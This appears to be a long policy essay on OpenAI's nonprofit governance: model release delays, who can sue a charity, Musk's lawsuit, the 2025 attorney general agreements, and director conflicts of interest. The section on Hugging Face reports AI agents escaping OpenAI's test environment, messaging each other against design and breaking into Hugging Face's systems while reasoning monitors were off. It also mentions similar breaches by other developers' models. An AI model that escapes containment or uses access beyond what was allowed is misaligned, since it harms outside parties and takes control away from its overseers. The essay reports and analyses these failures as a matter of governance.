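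OpenAI's management has also delayed models. In August 2026 it slowed work on one called Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's own safety framework required this. In September OpenAI held back another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI also paused training for two weeks after a security incident that summer and introduced controls that add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training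 for two weeks* (2026).

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after listing its shares. It put off the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved.

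### Does the legal form explain any of this?

Legal form explains little about which developers held back their models before 2023. OpenAI held back GPT-2 while it was a nonprofit, but companies did the same. Anthropic held back Claude, and Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA before ChatGPT appeared but kept it from the public, partly because it feared for its reputation. OpenAI was under nonprofit control when it released ChatGPT, which started the race.

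Commercial pressure explains more about when developers delay a model. In 2019 OpenAI had no products, so withholding GPT-2 cost it almost no revenue. Anthropic had no products in 2022 either, and most of its recent funding had come from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who shared its leaders' interest in AI safety. Google had a very profitable search business to protect. Once ChatGPT showed how much money a chatbot could attract, all three released models much faster. At Musk's trial, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the result: "Each company individually feels it needs to be in this race". He added that the race stops companies from pausing to solve the safety problem, which he thinks some of their employees would like to do, according to The Verge's *Sure is lucky that mentions of Grok’s safety issues got limited*.

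The delays of 2026 happened under much greater pressure, but they don't favour either form, because OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to wait. Anthropic's public shareholders could not have stopped its delay and may not have wanted to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what shareholders wanted.

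Legal form could matter more when the executives don't want to wait. Management chose or accepted nearly all the known delays, so they are better evidence about the executives than about the board. The two SSC requests are the most likely exceptions. If the committee overruled reluctant managers in either case, that would be evidence for nonprofit control.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter went much further than delay. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

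The promise addresses the main weakness of the break-even rule. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of a second and two years ahead of a third. If it pauses for a year, the second overtakes it. But if the second has promised to stop competing and help, the leader can pause for the year and still be a year ahead of the third. A nonprofit can make this promise more credibly than an ordinary company, whose directors would have to explain to shareholders why they were giving up an enormous market.

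But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safe enough and close enough to building AGI, and it can always find some fault. The Charter is not a contract, and a rival could not easily sue to enforce it. OpenAI's investors also expect it to compete. Its directors must put the mission first in safety decisions, but they could argue that whether to stop competing is a business decision. Competition law might also be an obstacle, since two leading companies would be agreeing not to compete.

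OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI probably came nearest to doing this in November 2023, when its old board briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, but those talks arose from the crisis over Altman rather than from the Charter. The promise would be stronger if an outside panel decided when its conditions applied, and if OpenAI's contracts with investors and cloud providers said what would happen next.

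### A waiting period for everyone

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the law to make all frontier developers slow down together. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal in full. After training a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the period. The aim is to stop AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can follow. The waiting period would not by itself stop a developer from selling the model, though Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases.

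Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period as an experiment, but it lasts only 14 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei described American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart", so a developer that waited 90 days could lose its whole lead. The gap between 14 days and 60 roughly indicates how much of the wait a developer that believes in waiting will give up when it has to act alone.

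A law would remove much of that disadvantage. Suppose one developer is two months ahead of another, and research stops completely during a waiting period. If the leader waits 90 days alone, it ends up a month behind. If both have to wait, it keeps its two-month lead. But if the law covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a follower whose new model merely matched the leader's might be exempt and could catch up while the leader waited. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of capability would avoid this.

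The public would still lose benefits if a law delayed every developer's releases. Rivals could no longer supply what was missing, so the break-even figure in the earlier example would rise from 0.12 to 0.6 percentage points. But a general delay should reduce the risk by much more, because it gives every developer time to make its models safer and no careless rival can take the lead. The delay is worthwhile if the companies use the time for safety work.

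The time gained might be modest. Lifland's group estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days after every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, and its six-week delay in training would delay them by only two or three days. These are middle values from very uncertain forecasts. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers the 14 days grossly inadequate, because even if six more generations of models separated the start of rapid self-improvement from a truly dangerous system, the waits would total 12 weeks.

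An American law also would not bind Chinese developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can slow China in other ways, such as tighter chip controls, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would require an agreement with China. They could both be right, since a lead of some months is long enough for a 90-day delay but not a five-year one.

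If such a law passed, a cautious board could insist on the legal minimum of 90 days without putting its company at a disadvantage to American rivals. A board that thought 90 days was too short would still put its company at a disadvantage if it waited longer than those rivals.

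## Giving outsiders the power to enforce the mission

A board that ignores its charity's purpose is breaking the law, but American law gives very few people standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim) to sue over it. People injured by an AI model can sue over their injuries, but they need separate standing to sue over the charity's purpose.

### Who can sue a charity

California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, lets these people sue over a charity's purpose:

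- the attorney general
- a director or officer of the charity
- a member acting in the charity's name, if it has members
- a person with a contractual or property interest in the charity's assets
- a relator, meaning a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue.

Directors know the most about what a charity is doing, but they have usually approved the decision that a lawsuit would challenge. A director who disagrees has to sue while still on the board. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court ruled that a director who sues and then loses their seat can continue the case. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left OpenAI's board that November without suing, so they probably lost the right to sue as directors.

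A relator pays for the case, and the attorney general can take it over or drop it at any stage. Almost everyone else can only ask the attorney general to act. In a January 2024 letter, for example, the consumer group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate whether to dissolve OpenAI's nonprofit, arguing that the for-profit arm had taken control of it (Lima-Strong, 2025, *5 Policy Questions Prompted by OpenAI's Restructuring*). The attorney general didn't have to act on the request, and Public Citizen had no obvious right to sue on the same claim.

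There is a reasonable case for keeping the list of who can sue short. OpenAI's stated beneficiary is all of humanity, so letting any beneficiary sue would allow suits from competitors and people with frivolous complaints. But a short list leaves most enforcement to the attorney general, and the offices that supervise charities are tiny. Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, counted about 355 full-time-equivalent staff nationwide, for more than a million charities. Nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time person. These figures are ten years old. For comparison, OpenAI alone had about 4,000 employees at the end of 2025. Charity officials also spend much of their time on dishonest fundraisers and embezzlement, which does little to prepare them to judge whether a developer tested a model properly.

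A shareholder who held stock when the directors misbehaved can sue without anyone's permission, and can first ask a court to make the company open its books. Lawyers often take these cases for a share of the money recovered, so the shareholder needn't be rich. A suit to make a charity keep to its purpose may recover no money, so few lawyers would take it for a share.

While OpenAI is unlisted, its shareholders need a 2% stake to enforce its duty to the public as a PBC. That stake is worth about $17 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation, and Microsoft and SoftBank each own that much, but the public does not.

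### Musk's case

Elon Musk tried to get around these limits by suing as a donor. He gave OpenAI's nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in a San Francisco state court in February 2024, then withdrew that case and filed another in federal court in August.

Musk's central claim was that his gifts to OpenAI had created a charitable trust, which arises when someone gives property and intends the recipient to use it for a charitable purpose. He said he gave on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit.

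In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion while Musk's lawsuit continued. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her calling the existence of a trust a "toss-up". She also noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. But if there was a trust, she wrote, the balance of fairness would "certainly tip" towards him. She offered an early trial. Fortune (2025) reported that the case would probably depend on whether a trust existed.

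Musk also asked to sue as a relator. California's attorney general turned him down in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The refusal was sensible because Musk, who owned a competing AI company and had just bid for the nonprofit, was an awkward representative of the public.

### The ruling on donors

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to end the case without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust to enforce. She refused in January 2026. Her reasoning, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), is the most useful thing the lawsuit has produced for anyone designing a charity.

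She began with *Holt*, a California Supreme Court case from 1964. Before *Holt*, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. The court extended that right to people with a "special interest" in the trust, such as trustees, partly because one public office could not watch every charity. The court worried about harassing lawsuits, but mainly ones brought by the general public.

A 2005 case then applied the idea to a donor. The L.B. Research and Education Foundation had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, on the condition that the money go to another medical school if UCLA didn't meet the foundation's terms. The foundation claimed that UCLA had failed to hire a qualified professor, and the court let it sue. The 2012 edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law that judges often follow, also lists the person who creates a charitable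 trust among those who may enforce it. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that a donor like Musk could sue.

OpenAI also objected that Musk gave much of the money through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity. The donor takes a tax deduction immediately and later recommends where the money should go, but no longer owns it. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the gifts, relying on *Pinkert*, a case in which a donor sued unsuccessfully over his fund's fees. The judge replied that Pinkert had never reserved a right to decide about fees, whereas Musk had kept and used a right to recommend gifts to OpenAI. She wrote that if giving through an intermediary destroyed a donor's standing to sue, many charitable trusts would be much harder to enforce.

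The parties also disagreed about what Musk's gifts were for. A gift to a hospital for medical research creates a trust, but an outright gift for the hospital's general purposes does not. OpenAI said Musk had made a general gift. The judge held that a gift can create a trust even if the donor's condition matches what the charity already does, such as a condition that an open-source nonprofit remain one. The judge left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached that condition.

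### A verdict about dates

Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial opened on 27 April 2026, according to Mekelburg and Burnson's *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (2026). The three remaining claims were that OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. Musk wanted the defendants to give up $134 billion, about 3,500 times what he had donated. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

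Some of the evidence was embarrassing for OpenAI. In autumn 2017 Greg Brockman and Altman assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit. Brockman then wrote in his private notes that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. OpenAI set up the capped-profit company in 2019, then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into it.

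Timing decided the case instead. On 18 May, after less than two hours, the nine jurors agreed unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Piedmont Exedra, *The jury leaves us hanging*, 2026). He had three years to sue over the trust and two over unjust enrichment. He filed in August 2024, so the trust claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the breach before August 2021.

Altman had sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI. Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little, so that he discovered the full extent of the change only in 2023.

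The jury was only advisory, so the judge could have reached a different conclusion. She accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the trust claim.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask for permission to appeal before the court dealt with the many other claims and counterclaims in the case. According to Fortune (2026), the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. When Musk ought to have known is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper*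 (2026) puts the chance of a reversal at "slim to none", which is probably about right.

### What the case left open

OpenAI won, but the verdict does not show that it kept its promises. The jurors never decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI's leaders broke it, or what a nonprofit must keep when it moves its staff and inventions into a company. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, was therefore wrong to tell the Daily Journal that they had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts".

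The ruling on standing remains in place for now and should encourage donors. But it is one trial judge's reading of California law, which other courts need not follow. If Musk's appeal goes ahead, OpenAI can ask the appeals court to reject that reading.

The time limit is a serious problem for anyone who wants to enforce a mission, because organisations tend to change gradually. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that its nonprofit still controlled the company, that it had capped investors' profits and that nothing important had changed. By the time the change was obvious, it was too late to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, so the state could in principle still examine the 2019 transfers, which is another reason enforcement depends so much on attorneys general.

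### The agreements of October 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had clear standing, and OpenAI did not want to complete its recapitalisation over their objections. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 that lasted more than a year. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out. Rob Bonta of California signed a written agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Jennings issued a statement that she did not object. The main terms are these:

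| Subject | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Appointing directors | Only the Foundation appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them, as long as it holds the Class N stock |
| Safety decisions | The PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money |
| Halting releases | The SSC stays a committee of the nonprofit and can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
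| Separate directors | The SSC's chair stays off the PBC's board, and within a year at least one other Foundation director does too |
| Public reports | The PBC reports on its progress towards the mission at least once a year |
| Notice | California gets 21 days' warning before the Foundation consents to a change of control or mission, a cut in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state |

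Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions and calls the mission-only rule the most important. OpenAI had to put the rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. If directors delay a profitable model for safety reasons and a shareholder sues them, they can answer that the law forbade them to consider the lost profit.

The SSC gets its authority from the nonprofit's board, which set out the committee's powers in September 2024. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC also gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives whatever information the PBC's directors regularly get. This is a big improvement on 2022, when the outside directors knew little.

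The Foundation can also veto several of the PBC's decisions, including a sale of the company, a change to its stated mission and new shares that could vote on directors. California's officials can meet senior executives every quarter and members of the Foundation's board twice a year. The Foundation pays for any experts the officials need to review a change that requires notice.

The only parties to the agreement are the attorney general and the nonprofit. Either can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone, but the text sets no penalty for breaking it. Many of the promises concern what the PBC will do, yet the PBC is not a party. A court could probably order the nonprofit to use its control over the PBC to make it comply, but that would be slower than an order against the company. The agreement gives donors, employees and the public no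 right to enforce it.

### Weak points in the text

The Foundation's control depends entirely on the Class N stock, and its board may decide to give that stock up. The agreement does not list giving up the stock among the steps that require notice, though the words "change of control" ought to cover it. Even with notice, the attorney general could not veto the plan and would have three weeks to study it and persuade a court to stop it. Delaware needed more than a year to review the last plan. It helps a little that the three weeks start only once OpenAI has supplied all the important facts.

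The directors could not lawfully give the stock away, because it is a charitable asset. But they might argue that selling it for $100 billion would do more for humanity than keeping the right to appoint a board. A court could find that argument hard to reject, because the mission can justify either selling the stock or keeping it.

The mission-only rule applies to "safety and security issues", which the California agreement does not define. Suppose OpenAI discovers that a lucrative new feature keeps lonely teenagers talking to ChatGPT for six hours a day. The directors may consider the revenue if they call the feature product design, but not if it is a safety issue. OpenAI also promised in the agreement to keep reducing risks to teenagers, which suggests that the feature should count as a safety issue, but a determined lawyer could argue otherwise. Budgets are even harder to classify, because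 nearly every decision about how many chips to allocate to safety research is also a decision about how many to allocate to paying customers.

The directors will normally decide for themselves which kind of issue they face, and outsiders may never learn that the question came up. A better text would give examples and let the SSC settle doubtful cases.

California and Delaware also had to trust OpenAI. Bonta's office stated that it was "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI had told it, and that it knew of no facts to the contrary. This gives the state some protection, because its promise not to object holds only if the information was accurate and complete. Lima-Strong similarly expected that both offices could reopen the matter if OpenAI broke its pledges. But they would first have to discover the problem, and then ask a judge to intervene in a company in which many people have invested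 since the deal.

The SSC's powers are less secure than they look. The nonprofit must give California advance notice of a material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need the state's consent. The committee's approval right rests on a contract between two bodies whose boards overlap heavily, and OpenAI only has to send California any important amendment "promptly". The PBC's own chief compliance officer also provides part of the yearly training on shared directors' duty to the mission.

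An attorney general who must win elections in one state may also hesitate to confront a large employer that could leave. The agreement opens with several paragraphs on the jobs, investment and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California, and its first promise is to keep both headquarters in the state. Those are good things for a Californian official to want, but they are unrelated to whether AGI benefits humanity.

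### Blue Cross of California

States have been much more successful at getting money out of such deals. Blue Cross of California was a nonprofit health insurer that had received tax advantages for decades. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a new for-profit company, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. At first the state let this go ahead without requiring anything for charity, because the nonprofit still existed and owned the other four-fifths.

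Consumer groups and state legislators objected that a charity's business had become commercial and that the public was owed its value. The state's commissioner of corporations, who regulated health plans at the time, had the most power over the deal, not the attorney general. After long negotiations, Blue Cross agreed to give the value of the business to charity. This created two foundations in 1996, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with combined assets of more than $3 billion. Both still make grants for health care.

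The state had some advantages with Blue Cross that it lacked with OpenAI. WellPoint's shares traded on a stock exchange, so everyone could see roughly what the business was worth. The commissioner could also refuse to let Blue Cross complete its plans, whereas no regulator licensed OpenAI to build AI. California later passed a law requiring the attorney general's consent before a for-profit buyer can take over a nonprofit hospital. A similar law for AI developers would replace OpenAI's 21 days' notice with a veto.

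The Blue Cross case shows that an official can reopen a deal years after the state allowed it and insist on full value for the public. But the remedy there separated the charity from the business. That was acceptable for health insurance, because a foundation with $3 billion can pay for clinics whoever owns the insurer. OpenAI's nonprofit exists partly to control how a company builds a dangerous technology, and no sum of money would let it do that from outside the company. The attorneys general were therefore right to insist in 2025 on control for the nonprofit as well as a fair price.

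### What a founder can write in

A founder who doesn't want to rely on one busy state office can give other people standing to sue. Donor agreements are the simplest way. The UCLA case offers a good model, because the donor put the conditions in writing and named where the money would go if the university broke them. Musk's terms, by contrast, had to be pieced together from emails and his own testimony. A donor to an AI laboratory could give $100 million on condition that a nonprofit keeps control, with the same amount passing to another named charity if the condition is broken. That charity would then have a strong reason to monitor the laboratory.

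The agreement should also make the laboratory confirm in writing each year that it is meeting the conditions. A false statement would give the donor a clear breach with a date, which should prevent most arguments about when the donor ought to have noticed. Because donors can die, lose interest or start a rival company, it would be wise to let a neutral body take over their rights. Donors also lose influence once investors are supplying most of the money.

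A laboratory could also have members, since in California a member can sue in the charity's name. Opening membership to anyone who pays a fee would risk a takeover, so the members could instead be ten institutions, such as universities, consumer groups and scientific societies. Each would have one vote on the board and on changes to the mission. They would also need a right to see documents so that they could tell when to sue.

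A founder could instead name one or two enforcers in the charity's governing documents, with no votes and no other role. The *Restatement of Trusts* supports this, because it treats an express power to control or advise a trustee as a special interest that gives the holder standing to sue. A separate contract would make the right safer in case a court disagreed. Enforcers should be able to inspect the SSC's records, question its chair and go to court over a short list of serious breaches, such as releasing a model that the committee had stopped.

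Enforcers need money that the board can't cut off during a dispute. For the OpenAI Foundation, $5 million a year would be about 0.003% of what it held at the end of 2025, and the foundation could pay ten years in advance. The main danger is that an enforcer uses the threat of a lawsuit to get grants for itself or its friends. The contract can forbid that and let the attorney general replace an enforcer that tries it.

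Stronger reporting duties would make all of these people more effective and would place very little burden on a developer. OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its progress, but it could fill that report with examples of hospitals and schools that use ChatGPT. A stricter rule would make a developer disclose whenever its safety committee delays a model, overrules management or is divided, with a short delay where publication would help attackers. A senior executive would sign the statement and face personal penalties if it were false. The developer could also extend the arrangement under which OpenAI's Foundation pays for California's experts to cover routine supervision as well as major changes. With $3 million a year, a charity office could employ perhaps ten AI specialists, more people than most of these offices had in total when Lott and colleagues counted them.

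## Checking whether nonprofit control works in practice

Outsiders can't attend OpenAI's board meetings, but they can check whether the nonprofit has the people, information and independence it would need to control the company. The table applies nine such checks to the period from the October 2025 recapitalisation to early December 2026.

| Check | Mark |
|---|---|
| **Legal powers:** does the nonprofit still hold the rights it kept in 2025? | Met |
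| **Directors:** do some serve only the nonprofit, and are they a majority? | Partly met |
| **Staff:** does anyone work full time on overseeing the company? | Unknown |
| **Information:** does the SSC hear of serious incidents in time to act? | Unknown |
| **Use:** has the nonprofit used its powers, even against managers' wishes? | Partly met |
| **Conflicts:** are directors free of personal stakes in OpenAI's business partners? | Not met |
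| **Mission:** do OpenAI's official statements of its purpose still include safety? | Partly met |
| **Money:** does the Foundation spend at a pace that fits its wealth? | Partly met |
| **Reporting:** has the company published its first yearly report on the mission? | Unknown |

The legal powers are the easiest to confirm. In September Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It found that OpenAI was keeping five of them, including the Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors. It presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. The remaining seven were doubtful, only partly met or not yet due. Even this well-informed group of critics could confirm only five, mainly because OpenAI publishes so little about its commitments.

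### Two directors out of eleven

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, was the only exception until 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. His appointment gave the Foundation the second separate director the states had required, about seven weeks before the deadline.

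*OpenAI Report Card*, a website on which critics graded OpenAI a year after the deal, says the appointment came at "the last minute", but the board made it seven weeks early. The website also suggests that the appointment was a public relations move, since it followed an uproar over OpenAI's safety, but the timing alone can't show why the board chose him.

The critics' objection to the number of shared directors is much stronger. A majority of eleven is six, so Kolter and Christiano would need to persuade four directors who also have duties to the company. If the other nine had to step aside because those duties conflicted, two people would be left to decide for the charity. In the Danish data, the companies that did best shared no more than a quarter of the foundation's directors, compared with 82% (nine of eleven) at OpenAI.

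Overlap between the two boards is easier to defend in safety decisions, where both must put the mission first and a director who sits on both shouldn't have to choose between them. But shared directors can face a conflict when the boards' financial interests differ, for example if the Foundation wants to sell a large block of shares just before the company tries to raise money.

### Who does the overseeing?

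The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalisation. They included Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, who runs its grants for making society more resilient to AI, and Jacob Trefethen, who runs its life sciences grants. Not For Private Gain found no sign in September that anyone was supervising the company full time, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. The SSC's members are part-time directors.

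The critics infer that these staff don't exist because OpenAI hasn't announced any, which is reasonable but not conclusive. The Foundation could have hired people quietly, and it published an appeal for recruits on 20 August. The company also has to lend the Foundation staff at no charge, so the SSC may be using company employees. That would help with the workload, but those employees would be checking their own bosses' decisions.

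Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified about this in May at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it didn't. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, so Taylor didn't quite admit that nobody was doing oversight. Still, it's an odd description of a charity whose most important job is to supervise the company, and the answer to the staffing check is probably no.

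Outside assessors may fill part of the gap. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They have the technical skill that part-time directors lack, but they work within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information from what they publish. They would do more for nonprofit control if the SSC could set their questions and read their unredacted findings.

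### What the safety committee knew about Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from the closed system in which OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face's computers. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and news reports:

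| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart begin exchanging messages. A team notices that month but doesn't see why it matters. |
| 27 June | Staff connect suspicious activity with a test, but advise that they needn't stop it. |
| 4 July | The agents crash one of OpenAI's internal servers. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after a repair. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an attack. |
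| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

When Not For Private Gain reviewed the incident, OpenAI had not made public whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. The ten days from 27 June to 7 July matter most, because if the committee had known then that agents were behaving suspiciously, it could have insisted on an explanation before the tests resumed. If nobody told it, its legal powers were of no use. If it knew and let the tests go ahead, the directors misjudged the danger. These possibilities call for different remedies, so it is important to find out which is true.

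The incident also exposed a limit of the SSC's best-known power, which is to halt a model's release, because OpenAI hadn't released these models. The committee's remit also covers development, so it could have asked how the company was containing its tests. A board that waits to review finished models will miss dangers that arise during development.

OpenAI has been fairly open about the technical failures. It published a long account on 26 August, called the incident a possible "warning shot" about losing control of AI, and admitted that its monitors of the models' reasoning had not been running on these tests. It also said the SSC would oversee its investigation. That is the right job for the committee, but outsiders can't learn from this what the committee knew in June.

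Not For Private Gain marks OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. This goes further than the evidence, because the rule concerns directors' reasons, and engineers can make terrible mistakes even if no director put profit ahead of safety. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious. The OpenAI incident is good evidence that nonprofit control didn't prevent a dangerous failure, but it does little to show that a different legal form would have.

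### California's investigation becomes a lawsuit

In October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the state had secured concessions from OpenAI ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). By early September 2026 his office was investigating the Hugging Face incident, and in November he sued.

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could endanger the public. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI assured people it strictly controlled its experimental tests while knowingly testing dangerous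 models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

As of early December, no court had decided whether these allegations were true. OpenAI has conceded some of the facts in its account, such as the missing monitors. The state will probably find it harder to establish what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand and whether their public assurances were false.

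The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary businesses, so the case may end without a ruling on whether the Foundation properly supervised the company. The case could still produce the best evidence on that question, because the state can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath. If the SSC received a warning in June, there should be a record of it.

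The lawsuit also shows that an elected attorney general can be willing to confront a large local employer, which was one doubt about relying on attorneys general, though Bonta did so only after a public disaster. He should be careful about who pays any penalty, because money taken from the Foundation would come out of a charity that exists for the public's benefit. A penalty on the company would fall mostly on its investors.

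### Has the board ever overruled managers?

Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, thought in October 2025 that the Foundation's control was an illusion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* quotes him saying there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values" on the company. He was inferring a lack of control from the absence of visible disagreement. Some evidence has appeared since then. Kolter testified in May that the SSC had twice formally requested delays.

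Kolter also testified that the company hadn't resisted. That is good news if the reason is that managers respect the committee, but the two delays don't show what would happen in a real dispute. Managers may have agreed because the delays were short and did the company little harm, or because they already had doubts about the models. Counting vetoes is also an imperfect test, since a respected committee may get its way before anyone needs to vote.

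The EyesOnOpenAI coalition's complaint that OpenAI's articles leave "safety and security decisions" undefined relies less on inference, because anyone can confirm it by reading the articles. But the missing definition doesn't show that OpenAI interprets the phrase narrowly. To know that, the coalition would have to see how the board handles actual cases.

OpenAI's defence also has a gap, because it infers actual control from legal control. OpenAI points out, correctly, that the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. The best reason to doubt the inference is that the old nonprofit board had just as clear a right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, yet had to reverse its decision within four days.

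### Directors who do business with OpenAI

Several directors could profit personally from deals that OpenAI makes. *OpenAI Report Card* describes three cases, drawing partly on documents from Musk's lawsuit:

- **Cerebras**, a chipmaker, signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares in it.
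- **Helion Energy** is developing fusion power and has been in talks to sell electricity to OpenAI. Altman's stake in it is worth about $1.7 billion.
- **Sierra** builds customer-service chatbots with OpenAI's models and is one of its official partners. Bret Taylor is its chief executive.

Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI total more than $2 billion. If a contract with OpenAI raised Helion's value by 10%, Altman would gain $170 million. A director in that position shouldn't help decide whether OpenAI signs the contract.

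The problem extends beyond these three companies. Not For Private Gain found that, before Christiano joined, six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026 and run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Being a customer is a weaker conflict than owning shares in a supplier, because Vélez's bank could buy AI elsewhere. But a board recruiting members specifically to supervise the company could easily have found people without such ties.

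OpenAI's description of its structure, written before the 2026 appointments, lists every director except Altman as independent. The agreement with California lets the company's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence, so directors with outside interests may be judging the interests of their colleagues.

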